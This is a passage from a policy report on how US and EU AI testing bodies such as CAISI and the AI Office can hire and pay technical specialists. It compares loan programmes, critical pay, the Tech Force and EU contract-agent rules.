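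OPM advises agencies to guarantee in the loan agreement that a researcher can return to her old position or a comparable one, which makes a loan attractive to a professor with tenure. But OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on loan, even excellent researchers, because the programme is not meant for changing careers.

A scientist on loan to an agency can lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but she can't fully supervise federal employees, which includes rating, disciplining and rewarding them. At CAISI, she could direct the testing of a model, but a federal employee would have to supervise the testers.

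### Why a simple agreement takes months

According to OPM, an agency needs no outside approval and "simply" signs a written agreement. In GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), officials at the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration said the procedure was easy and that borrowing someone was quicker than hiring an employee or a contractor. But *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, a guide from the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, puts the average time from the first paperwork to the first day at three to six months, with some assignments taking a year to start.

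The researcher's employer must first agree to the loan. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that academics can struggle to get such leave even in ordinary times and with plenty of notice. If the employer is new to the programme, the agency must then certify it, which the agency can't do until it has a particular person in mind. The employer and the agency must also agree on duties, leave, conflict-of-interest rules and who pays what, and their lawyers may exchange several drafts.

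The Institute thinks the legal work on a single agreement could take only days, or about two weeks and possibly more if an agency had to negotiate many at once. Most of a six-month wait must therefore come from other steps, probably getting the university's permission, checking for conflicts of interest and obtaining security clearance, none of which the Act speeds up.

The officials' account may still be accurate. GAO found that their agencies mostly borrowed people through existing professional relationships and rarely advertised. The agencies often knew whom they wanted, and many of the lending organisations had presumably signed such agreements before. Certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it, so a second loan from the same non-profit should be faster. A new testing body that wants someone from a small safety organisation is more likely to face the slower process.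 Relying on existing contacts can also shut out better candidates, as with AISI's exceptions.

No good government-wide figures exist on these assignments. GAO found that OPM lacked complete data even on how many assignments agencies made. It recommended that OPM collect the data, but OPM disagreed.

The four agencies used the programme very little. People on loan made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce in every year from 2016 to 2020. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reports 64 people on loan at the Defense Department in fiscal 2020, though the department couldn't say whether some of its branches had any. Officials told GAO that many managers had never heard of the programme. The Energy Department had also lost candidates who didn't want to accept the limits on what officials may do after they leave.

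The programme can nevertheless bring in AI specialists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, used it to borrow a manager for its AI programmes. DARPA officials credited one of the resulting projects with major advances in voice recognition.

An agency could avoid the wait by signing agreements in advance for occasional work and calling people in when it needs them. But the lender has the right to withdraw, and in an emergency involving an AI system, a university laboratory or a group like METR might want to keep its best people.

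### Paying more than the agency's own ceiling

The agency can take on the researcher by appointment or by detail. Under an appointment, she becomes a temporary federal employee on federal pay. Under a detail, she stays on the university's payroll at her usual salary, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. A detail is the better choice when the university pays more than the government can. The four agencies in GAO's review used only details.

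Suppose a university pays a computer scientist $250,000 a year and spends another $75,000 on her benefits, a total of $325,000. A federal agency can pay its own staff no more than $195,000 for similar work. (All these figures are invented.) If she took an ordinary job at the agency, her salary would fall by $55,000 a year. On a detail, she keeps her $250,000 salary, and the agency and the university negotiate how to divide the $325,000.

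| Agreement (invented figures) | Agency pays | University pays | Foundation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency refunds everything | $325,000 | $0 | $0 |
| University bears a tenth | $292,500 | $32,500 | $0 |
| Agency limits its refund to $195,000 | $195,000 | $130,000 | $0 |
| Same limit, with a grant to the university | $195,000 | $0 | $130,000 |
| Grant covers everything | $0 | $0 | $325,000 |

The choice matters a lot to a small centre, because the difference between the first and last rows is almost as much as the $350,000 a year that IFP estimated CAISI spends on one technical employee.

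The law lets a borrowed researcher earn more than the people she works with, but the agency or her home institution has to agree to pay for it. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share, with exceptions when one of them can't afford it. NASA officials told GAO that some universities had no money to contribute. Agencies may also limit what they will pay, and DARPA officials named their agency's own salary limits as one of the biggest barriers to using the programme.

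### When a foundation pays

In the last two rows of the table, a foundation gives the money to the university, which continues to pay its employee. The grant goes to the university because most agencies have no legal power to accept such a gift. The foundation can't pay the researcher directly because federal law forbids people on loan from taking outside pay for their government work, except from their employer under the agreement.

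The Institute for Law & AI considers foundation money a useful way to bring in expensive specialists, but warns that using it takes a lot of preparation. A non-profit that lends an employee may need the money even more than a university does, because it has fewer people to cover for them.

Philanthropic funding of people who work on AI policy is controversial. NIST staff reportedly objected to Paul Christiano's links to effective altruism, and campaigners attacked the British Taskforce for similar links. A grant that pays an official's salary is a much more concrete link than shared beliefs. A foundation could also influence an agency's work without instructing anyone. If it offered CAISI ten free experts on how AI might escape human control and none on fraud, the centre would probably do more work on loss of control, even if all ten were honest.

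Supporters can reply that the agency decides whom to accept and what they work on, and that it can end an assignment at any time. People on loan are subject to the main federal conflict-of-interest laws. And if the agency refuses the money, it may have to do without the expertise or rely more on AI companies, which have a larger financial stake in the results.

These are good answers to the charge that a funder controls individual decisions, but they don't address its influence over which subjects the agency studies. Conflict-of-interest law mainly covers money, and a foundation may care a great deal about a policy without standing to profit from it. A manager with a small budget also finds it hard to turn down a free expert. An agency could reduce the problem by deciding which specialists it needs before it talks to funders, and by publishing who pays for each assignment. The written agreement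 already has to cover how the agency and the lender share costs, so it would be easy to add the name of any foundation funding the lender.

### The National Science Foundation's long experience

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at American universities, has for decades used borrowed scientists, whom it calls rotators. In October 2024, around 300 of its roughly 2,000 staff were not federal employees. Rotators help decide which research the agency funds, so NSF's record is the best available guide to what happens when an agency relies heavily on borrowed staff.

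The loans were expensive. In GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018), IPA rotators averaged 12% of the workforce but 17% of staff costs over the ten years to 2017, so the average rotator cost about 50% more than the average for other staff. The comparison exaggerates the premium because the other staff include clerical and junior employees, while rotators are mostly experienced scientists. But GAO noted that some rotators cost more than permanent employees, and that no federal salary cap applied to them.

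From fiscal 2017, NSF required the home institutions of new IPA rotators to pay 10% of their salary and benefits. Even if this had cut the cost of every rotator by 10%, rotators would still have cost about 35% more on average than other staff. NSF could waive the payment, and an audit by the NSF Office of Inspector General raised concerns about how it approved waivers and documented its salary calculations. The U.S. Code's *Personnel oversight* provision for NSF requires the agency to explain to congressional committees in writing each year why any rotator is paid above the top rate for senior executives.

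The National Science Foundation (NSF) reached a more favourable conclusion in its *IPA Rotator Study* (2022). According to GAO's summary, the programme seemed to help NSF meet its goals at a lower cost than would otherwise be possible. NSF was judging its own programme, but the two findings are compatible, because a rotator may cost more than the average employee and still cost less than persuading the same professor to give up her university job.

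The effect of turnover is harder to measure. NSF listed turnover as a drawback of using rotators and fresh ideas as a benefit, but told GAO that rotators were so mixed in with permanent staff that evaluating them separately would not be easy. Because loans are limited to four years, an agency that keeps 300 people on loan must replace an average of at least 75 a year, or 150 if nobody extends beyond two years.

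A government that wants to shrink an agency quickly can also let the loans run out. In a May 2025 memo to staff, *Workforce Restructuring Actions*, the National Science Foundation announced that it would cut temporary staff of all kinds, including IPA rotators, from 368 to about 70. It did not intend to renew appointments when they expired. It planned to keep some people in five fields, including AI, so an AI specialist had a better chance of staying than most. But that protection came from the President's priorities, which can change much faster than a research programme.

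Conflicts of interest have been a problem for even longer. Many rotators come from universities that apply for NSF grants, and they may want grants themselves when they return. GAO's *National Science Foundation Conflict of Interest Problems With Grants* (1981) identified a significant number of problem cases among short-term staff who evaluated grant proposals. In 2017, according to GAO, NSF's inspector general was still calling for better controls on conflicts among people on loan. A testing body would face a similar problem if, for example, someone on loan from METR helped CAISI decide whether to pay METR for an evaluation.

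NSF also let rotators manage federal employees. OPM's older guidance said that people on loan "may exercise supervision over federal employees", although its officials usually advised against letting them handle performance reviews. OPM tightened the written guidance in July 2022 after GAO pointed out the confusion, but NSF kept its rotators in supervisory roles.

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) counted 27 rotators, or staff on loan, among the agency's 279 supervisors in October 2024. They managed 197 people directly and 827 through other managers, together about half the workforce. They also held six of the eight posts heading NSF's scientific directorates and half of the 36 division directorships. OPM had told NSF in September 2024 that the arrangement was not allowed, but over the next three months NSF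 still had four supervisory jobs open to people on loan.

NSF says it has since solved the problem. *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026) reports that career employees now lead seven of the eight directorates and the eighth post is vacant. The remaining assistant directors, who used to run the directorates, still provide scientific leadership.

The change was easier because NSF had paired most of its borrowed leaders with permanent deputies. All seven new heads had been deputy assistant directors, so they already knew the staff and the work. The British Taskforce had also paired its outside chair with a career official. A centre of about 40 people would find it expensive to give every borrowed team leader a permanent deputy, but it could at least do so for its most important teams.

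### Two routes for people without a lender

An agency that wants to bring in someone from a company has two main alternatives to the IPA, and neither requires a competition. It can appoint the person as an expert or consultant, or it can use Schedule A, a list of job categories that OPM lets agencies fill without the usual examination of candidates. The table follows the Institute for Law & AI's comparison.

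| | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Anyone, including company staff and independent researchers | Usually anyone, though one category is only for university faculty |
| Pay | At most about $163,000 a year in 2025; can work unpaid | Ordinary federal scale; no cost-sharing or unpaid option |
| Work | Can't do regular employees' work or fill staff shortages | Fewer limits; some categories allow the same work as regular employees |
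| Time limit | Two years for those who work more than half-time; none for occasional work | Depends on the category, from 60 days in a year to four years in total |
| Time to hire | Possibly short, but the agency has to check that the role is lawful | Usually weeks or months |

The ban on consultants doing regular employees' work is a serious problem for a testing body. CAISI's staff evaluate models, so a consultant from a security company could not join them to help with a backlog. The agency would have to define a separate task for her, such as advising on a method that nobody at the centre had used, and its reviewers might still narrow the role or reject it.

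Consultants who give up their government pay can still be paid by their employer. An AI company could therefore in effect lend CAISI an expert, which the IPA doesn't allow. Agencies seem to use unpaid consultants sparingly. The Institute cites an audit of the Federal Trade Commission, which had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021. The auditors reported that the commission had no documented process for finding them.

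Schedule A suits short emergencies better. One category covers any critical hiring need, but only for 30 days, with one 30-day extension. In that time, a specialist could help investigate the theft of a model but would barely have become familiar with a long research project. Another category allows university faculty to work up to 130 days a year without an agreement between the agency and the university.

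### Rob Reich's leave from Stanford

It is not clear whether the US institute has used the IPA. The most likely case is Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who became a senior adviser to the AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Axios reported that he would be "on public service leave" from the university, but that does not establish the legal form of his government job. He could have been on an IPA assignment, but he could equally have been a consultant or held a faculty appointment under Schedule A.

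Adam Russell joined at the same time from the University of Southern California as chief vision officer. The announcement doesn't say whether he was on leave, so there is even less reason to assume the university lent him. The other three people Axios named were Christiano; Mara Quintero Campbell, who had worked elsewhere in the Commerce Department; and Mark Latonero, who came from the White House science office. Axios did not describe any of them as on leave.

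The legal form of Reich's appointment affects who paid him, how long he could stay and whether Stanford could call him back. If the institute published this information for each adviser, outsiders could check for conflicts of interest, and other governments could see which legal arrangements had been used to bring these people in.

### Opening the programme to companies

In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI proposed that Congress consider letting companies that employ AI security specialists lend staff to the government under the IPA, with "appropriate safeguards against undue influence". It was mainly concerned that the government might need people from these companies within days in a national emergency. Cost-sharing would let the staff keep their salaries.

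Letting companies lend staff would take more than adding them to the list of eligible lenders in the present rules. A university can recall a professor at any time, which is inconvenient for the agency but rarely suspicious. If a company had the same right, it could withdraw an engineer just as she began to find faults in its product, or hint that it might. Congress could require the company to leave her in place until the investigation ended, unless she wanted to go.

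The guaranteed return to her old job protects a professor's independence, because she doesn't have to please anyone in government or industry to have a job afterwards. It could have the opposite effect on an engineer on loan from an AI company, who would know that her next manager might read her findings. Conflict-of-interest law already keeps people on loan out of matters in which their employer has a financial interest, so she could not test her own company's models. She might also have to avoid its competitors' models, if the results could affect her employer's sales. Because the industry has so few leading companies, that might leave her very little to test.

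She could still do useful work that doesn't involve judging a particular company's model, such as building test software or training CAISI's staff. Congress could start by allowing company loans only for such tasks. But that would not meet the need the Institute had in mind, since in an emergency the government may want an engineer because she knows the model that has gone wrong.

The Institute also suggested a new hiring authority for AI emergencies, or a Schedule A category for them, which OPM could create without Congress. The specialist would then be a federal employee, and her company could not end the appointment, but the government would have to pay her on the ordinary federal scale. She could keep her company salary only if the agency gave her a special status for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year. If she were expected to work more than that, the agency itself would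 need a way to pay her more.

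## Higher pay ceilings and two-year terms in the US government

An AI specialist on an ordinary US government salary faces a pay cap, whichever hiring route the agency used. Congress limits General Schedule salaries to the fourth level of the Executive Schedule, a five-level scale for Cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees. The highest General Schedule salary in Washington was therefore $195,200 in 2025. An OPM notice records a 1% rise for January 2026, which would take the cap to about $197,000.

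Since late 2025 the US government has made it easier to pay a small number of people far more. It has also hired engineers for two-year terms, so that they give up company pay only briefly.

### Who can earn $400,000

Since 1990 the law has let agencies offer "critical position pay" above the ceiling. The post must need an extremely high level of expertise and be critical to an important mission, and the extra money must be necessary to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified. At most 800 posts across the government can have it at once.

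The $400,000 figure comes from *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*, a memorandum that President Trump signed on 29 May 2026. It allows salaries up to that level for as many as 400 posts in "investment programs related to national security". The higher pay is meant to attract investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals who can expand American supplies of critical minerals and advanced materials. The memorandum doesn't mention testing AI systems.

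The final rule from OPM, the federal personnel office, came three months later and covers critical pay in general. *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), in force since 26 August, sets the normal maximum at the top level of the Executive Schedule, $253,100. Agencies previously had to show "exceptional circumstances", which no regulation defined, to reach that level, and needed the President's written approval to exceed it. Now the director of OPM approves higher salaries after consulting the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The rule sets no limit on these higher salaries, so the director could in principle approve $400,000 for an AI researcher too.

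OPM's director, Kupor (2026), writes in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* that an agency requesting critical position pay must explain why other tools, such as direct hire or recruitment bonuses, would not fill the post. To pay more than $253,100, it also needs market evidence, which could include a competing job offer. A single request can cover a group of identical posts.

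An agency can keep critical pay in place for as long as the post requires it, but it reviews each salary every year, and either the agency or OPM can reduce it. An employee who was warned in advance of a reduction can't appeal it, but she doesn't have to repay anything. A researcher who left a company for a $400,000 government salary could be earning less than $200,000 a year or two later, so she should probably treat the higher salary as temporary when she compares offers.

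None of these documents mentions a post at CAISI. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) lists the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, among the agencies that will use the $400,000 posts, but the posts are for people with dealmaking experience in industries such as semiconductors and shipbuilding. The May memorandum therefore almost certainly doesn't cover CAISI's model testers.

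CAISI could still apply for critical pay under the general rule. OPM's examples of suitable posts include leaders of advanced research, and its guidance extends critical pay to single-agency pay systems, which should include NIST's pay bands. It is unclear whether CAISI has applied. None of its teams were hiring at the end of September, so it could have used the money mainly to keep existing staff.

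Congress may settle the pay question separately. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broad House AI bill would give CAISI $300 million over three years and let it hire "critical technical experts" above the usual pay limits. The bill would also override state AI laws, which Democrats oppose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. CAISI's pay provision would have a better chance of passing in a narrower bill.

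### Permission to pay more is not enough

Agencies have barely used critical pay. In 2025, OPM authorised it for 65 posts in 15 agencies. Only nine of those agencies reported using it, for a total of 25 people, or about 3% of the 800 posts the law allows.

OPM blames its own old rules, which it calls an artificial barrier. The rules may well have discouraged agencies from applying, but they can't explain why about 40 posts that already had approval went without the higher pay. Some of those posts may have been vacant, or their agencies may not have had the money. Critical pay comes with no extra funding, and Kupor tells agencies to check with their budget offices before applying. One salary of $400,000 would take 4% of CAISI's $10 million appropriation for 2026, before benefits.

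The Department of Homeland Security has had much wider freedom over pay. In 2014 Congress let it create its own pay and hiring system for cybersecurity staff, outside the General Schedule. The department opened the Cybersecurity Talent Management System almost seven years later, in November 2021. It first had to design new ways of describing jobs, testing applicants and setting salaries. If a new AI testing body received the same freedom and took as long to use it, several generations of models would be released before it hired anyone under the new system.

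Recent staff losses at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the system's first users, also show that pay can do little about some staffing problems. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA lost nearly a third of its workforce in the first months of Trump's second term, as the administration pushed to shrink the government. About 600 people took a buyout. One former senior official said they knew nobody who had wanted to leave.

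CISA is now trying to replace them. It has added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more, but in September about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearance. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't measure how well the special pay system works for the people on it. Still, the staff cuts and clearance delays show that competitive pay doesn't prevent the government from shrinking its workforce or speed up vetting.

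### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, OPM launched the US Tech Force, which places engineers, most of them early in their careers, in federal agencies for terms of up to two years. Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent* gives an expected salary of $150,000 to $200,000, so most participants would fit under the ordinary pay ceiling.

Private companies nominate a smaller group of experienced managers for temporary government service. The partner companies include OpenAI, Google Public Sector, xAI and Palantir, and FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that nine more joined in 2026. The partners also provide training and have agreed to help participants find private-sector jobs afterwards.

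The programme started slowly:

| Date | Target or result |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Target of 1,000 hires by the end of March |
| May 2026 | About 200 hired, of whom around ten had started work |
| June 2026 | Still roughly 200 hired; the first recruit from a partner company had started |
| November 2026 | About 500 had started work |

The target comes from Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). The November figure comes from Robles (2026), *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, and is consistent with the White House's count of nearly 500 hires. Robles counted engineers who had joined their agencies. This matters because in May the number of people hired was about 20 times the number at work.

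Tech Force therefore reached 500 recruits, half of its target, more than seven months after the deadline. It still did better than earlier schemes. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI talent surge hired around 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps, a similar early-career programme, had 70 fellows in its 2024 group. But the government had lost more than 16,500 people from IT jobs since Trump took office, according to OPM data that FedScoop cites, so the 500 recruits would replace about 3% of them.

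It is unclear how much this would help a testing body. OPM has described Tech Force participants as working on separate technology projects, with no role in making policy. An engineer who can modernise a benefits system may not know how to test whether a language model would help someone attack a power grid.

### Leave from a company, with shares

Companies can't lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but Tech Force offers a similar arrangement. Managers take unpaid leave from their companies and become full-time federal employees on federal salaries. They technically remain employed by their companies and can return when their terms end.

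She can also keep her shares. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported that Kupor, when he announced the programme, said managers on leave would not have to sell theirs. Shares that she did not own yet raised a harder legal question. Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares at regular intervals while the person stays with the company. If hers kept turning into shares while she worked for the government, the company might seem to be paying a federal official, which is a crime under section 209 of the federal criminal code.

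The Justice Department decided that this could be lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) explains that the law forbids outside payments with an "intentional, direct link" to government work. In the case OPM described, the company had awarded the units before anyone discussed government service. The units depended only on her remaining an employee, and the company treated people on other kinds of leave the same way. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that the units were pay for work she had already done for the company.

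Suppose an engineer has $300,000 of stock units that turn into shares in equal amounts over three years (invented figures). If the units keep turning into shares during a one-year government term, she would receive $100,000 worth at no cost to the government, on top of her federal salary. Without this arrangement, she would lose that money by leaving, and an agency that wanted to compensate her would have to apply for critical pay.

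The Office's conclusion depends heavily on the facts it assumed. OPM asked it to assume that participants would stay out of any matter affecting their company. It also expected them to hold mid-level posts (GS-14) with little chance to influence the agency in the company's favour. The opinion doesn't cover executives' more complicated pay packages or stock units from start-ups. An AI company's engineer who tested frontier models at CAISI would fit these assumptions much less well than one who updated software at the Treasury. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that ethics experts and public-sector lawyers were sceptical even about the ordinary programme.

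OPM plans to use the same arrangement for the $400,000 investment posts. Someone on leave from an investment firm could then collect the federal salary and keep her deferred pay.

### The case for tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, also wants CAISI to recruit people for short terms. At a House hearing in July 2026, he said that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI needs more money to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

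The financial side of his argument is strong. A researcher who earns $500,000 at a company and would earn $200,000 in government (invented figures) would give up $600,000 over a two-year tour and $3 million over a ten-year career. Even if the government raised her pay to $400,000, the ten years would cost her $1 million, so she might accept a two-year tour at $200,000 and still refuse a ten-year career at $400,000.

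Short terms also bring in people who have recently worked on the systems they will test. Someone who left a company five years ago would know much less about how it trains and protects its models today.

But new staff need time to become useful. If a tester takes six months to learn the centre's methods, she spends a quarter of a two-year tour learning, or half of a one-year tour. A centre of 40 people on two-year tours would also have to replace 20 of them every year. Companies would have to get used to new testers each year, which could make them slower to share unreleased models.

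The Presidential Innovation Fellows program already brings established technologists into government for one-year tours. According to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*, the 2026 group has 17 fellows, two of them at NIST, though the announcement doesn't link either to CAISI. Earlier fellows were among the short-term and probationary staff the administration dismissed in February 2025. Candidates have to consider that a tour may end early, and that risk is probably higher than average at CAISI because its leadership and mission have changed so often.

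Tours would work best alongside a permanent core of staff who train newcomers and maintain relationships with companies. Kratsios's remarks don't rule out such a core, but he explains only how to attract the temporary staff, and a centre with a small budget may be tempted to spend less on the permanent ones.

### Two bills on technology staff

A House bill of November 2026 would make it easier for Tech Force participants to stay in government after their two-year terms, according to *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). The bill's sponsor is James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat.

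FedScoop had described participants as free to choose between government and the private sector after their two years. The need for a bill suggests that staying is more complicated, much as an AISI researcher on a two-year exception normally has to win an open competition for a permanent job. A faster route would let an agency keep someone after seeing her work for two years, which is better evidence than an interview. But people who entered through a temporary programme could then take permanent jobs without competing against other applicants. Walkinshaw's party will control the House from January, so he should have a better chance if he has to reintroduce the bill.

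The other proposal, the BRIDGE AI Act, comes from Vince Fong, a California Republican. ExecutiveGov describes it as a pilot programme at CISA to bring in specialists in AI and other new technologies from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and private companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already covers most of the other sources, so the main change would be the addition of private companies. Trying out company secondments would be safer at CISA than at CAISI, because CISA's main job is to defend government networks and infrastructure, not to evaluate frontier models. An engineer from an AI company could help CISA find weaknesses in a federal network without judging her employer's product.

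### A few very high salaries or a rise for everyone

Critical pay and AISI's technical allowance address different recruitment problems. The table shows two ways a centre with 40 technical staff on $200,000 each could spend another $2 million a year. As in the earlier AISI example, a researcher is assumed to accept half of what a company offers.

| Use of the money (invented figures) | Staff who gain | Their new salary | Highest company offer it can match |
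|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | 0 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Equal rise for everyone | 40 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Very high pay for a few | 10 | $400,000 | $800,000 |

The equal rise helps if the centre keeps losing good engineers to slightly better offers, while the high salaries help if it can't find anyone to lead its teams. The high salaries are riskier because the centre has to pick the right ten people, and the other 30 will know that those colleagues earn twice as much. Britain's allowance is closer to the equal rise.

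American law makes the equal rise much harder. A salary of $250,000 is above the ordinary ceiling, so all 40 posts would need critical pay, and the centre would have to show that each one required someone exceptionally well qualified. The 40 posts would also take up scarce critical-pay places, since only 335 remain for the rest of the government if agencies fill the 400 investment posts and keep the 65 they had in 2025.

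CAISI could more realistically request critical pay for the heads of its six teams. Based on the figures in the table, this would cost $1.2 million a year, or 12% of its 2026 appropriation. It might attract leaders the centre could not otherwise afford, but the engineers who run the tests would still receive ordinary pay.

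## The EU AI Office: contract agents

The AI Office hires technical specialists as contract agents rather than permanent officials. They start on a one-year contract, can stay for at most six years and are paid on a fixed scale. Unlike AISI, the Office pays no allowance for scarce technical skills, and its salaries are far below the $400,000 now possible in Washington.

Recruits get to enforce a law, the EU's AI Act. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained new powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now investigate them, order them to correct problems and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the extra staff it wants for this work won't arrive before 2027.

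### The kinds of EU staff

Permanent officials enter the Commission by passing a competition and can stay until they retire. Temporary agents fill a vacant post for a set period or do highly specialised work. Contract agents add capacity in fields where the Commission has too few officials. Seconded national experts are usually civil servants whom a member state lends to the Commission but continues to employ.

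| Type of staff | How they are chosen | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | Competition | Until retirement |
| Temporary agent (2025 AI Office post) | Interview, after officials and people who passed a competition have had priority | 5 years |
| Contract agent in a Commission department (Article 3b) | Open database, multiple-choice test and interview | 6 years |
| Contract agent in an EU agency (Article 3a) | Similar selection | No limit after the second renewal |
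| Seconded national expert | Loan from a national administration | Until the loan ends |

The AI Office can hire outsiders as temporary agents, but other candidates have priority. When it needed a team leader for technical requirements in 2025, it first advertised the post inside the EU institutions and to people who had already passed a competition. Under the job notice, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), the Office could hire a temporary agent only if none of those candidates was the best fit. The first contract would last one to three years and could be extended once, by up to two years. Under rules that the European Commission (2013) adopted, another kind of temporary agent can have a contract of up to four years and then up to two more.

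Contract agents don't have to wait behind officials in this way, which makes them the easier choice for a new team. They were also already common at the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.10.2017 on the general provisions for implementing Article 79(2)* (2017), which sets the detailed rules, states in its preamble that contract staff made up about 20% of the Commission's workforce in 2015. The AI Office therefore needed no new law or special permission to use them, unlike AISI, which had to agree a pilot with its regulator.

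The drawback of hiring contract agents is their rank. According to EU Careers' *Contract staff*, even the top group works under the supervision of officials or temporary staff. A leading researcher on such a contract could design the tests for a new model but could not run the unit. Scientists on loan to American agencies face a similar limit.

### What an agency could have offered

The six-year limit applies because the AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Contract agents in such a department fall under Article 3b of the EU's employment conditions, which covers "auxiliary tasks". Their time in all Article 3b jobs counts towards the six years, even if they change function group.

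EU agencies hire contract agents under Article 3a instead. Under the Commission's version of the rules for these contracts, the first contract normally lasts one or two years and the first renewal at least one more. A second renewal must be open-ended, so a researcher could have a permanent contract after as little as two years. Agencies apply these rules to their own contract staff. One example is BEREC's support agency, which assists Europe's telecoms regulators (BEREC, 2019).

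An AI agency could have offered open-ended contracts. But it would have needed its own founding law and administration, while the Commission could open the AI Office in June 2024 with its existing staff and systems. An agency would have helped to keep people in their fifth or sixth year, but it would have done little for candidates who found the salary too low, because agencies also pay contract agents on the EU scale.

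A contract agent at the AI Office who wants to stay in the EU institutions has two main options. She can try to become an official through an internal competition, a route the Commission wants its best contract staff to use. After three years, she may also be able to apply for an Article 3a job, if the department with the vacancy opens it to people like her. Taking that job would mean leaving the AI Office for somewhere else, such as an EU delegation abroad.

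The 2017 decision allows a first Article 3b contract to last from one to three years, but the AI Office's job advertisements offer only one, the shortest normal length. The first nine months are probationary, so someone who gives up a job and moves her family to Brussels will have only three months of secure employment left after passing probation. A three-year contract would be more attractive, and the Commission could still dismiss her during probation if she couldn't do the work. The Commission probably offers shorter contracts because its budget is set yearly.

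### Applying for a job in 2027

In July 2026, the European Commission was advertising for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to join the Office (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). It expects to have about 40 posts for them during 2027.

She meets the basic conditions because she is an EU citizen, speaks Estonian fluently and knows English, which counts as her second EU language. An American or British colleague with the same skills could not apply without also holding EU citizenship.

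She also has a degree. *Make a difference* (2026), a separate European Commission notice for a legal officer, requires contract agents at this level to have at least three years of university study and accepts only diplomas that an EU country has issued or recognised. The AI Office therefore can't hire a self-taught researcher, although NIST could for a similar job. The Commission does seem to have relaxed its requirements slightly. In 2024 it asked technology specialists for a master's degree and a year of technical experience, but the 2026 call sets neither condition for them.

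An applicant must register in a permanently open database run by the EU's personnel selection office, EPSO, and pick the profile that suits her. By midday on 8 September, she must also send the AI Office a form to express her interest. If she sends the form without registering, the Commission won't consider her.

She then waits for a vacancy to arise, when recruiters search the forms for the best matches. They may ask her to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test, invite her to an interview, or both. She has to pass the test before she can start, but passing it doesn't guarantee her a job. The Commission doesn't mention a coding exercise or any other practical test, so her interviewers will have to judge from conversation whether she can find weaknesses in a model. AISI, by contrast, asks technical applicants to complete at least one skills assessment.

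If the panel chooses a candidate, she hands over her diplomas and other documents, has a medical check-up and becomes subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

Even if a post is ready on 1 January 2027, a candidate will have waited 115 days since the deadline, longer than the average British or American civil-service hire takes. If her post comes up in December 2027, she will have waited about 15 months. It may never come up, because the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission also reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

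Collecting applications before the money is certain still makes sense, because recruiters can start interviewing the day after the budget passes. But candidates have to wait without knowing whether the jobs will be funded, and those with other offers are the least likely to do so.

The AI Office has also already begun enforcement work. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, ten days before the application deadline. Some requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Existing staff will have to review the answers and decide how to respond.

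### How many people the Office has

The AI Office's first calls for staff, one for technology specialists and one for administrative assistants, opened on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Technology specialists had until 27 March to apply, and the Commission expected to interview them between late spring and autumn. An applicant interviewed in October would have waited more than six months.

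Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, reports that this round and another in July 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. Progress towards the Office's overall target was slower:

| Date | Staff in the whole Office | Staff working on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 promised for June | Not stated |
| Early 2025 | About 85 | About 30 |
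| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not stated |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in the safety unit, 34 in regulation and compliance |

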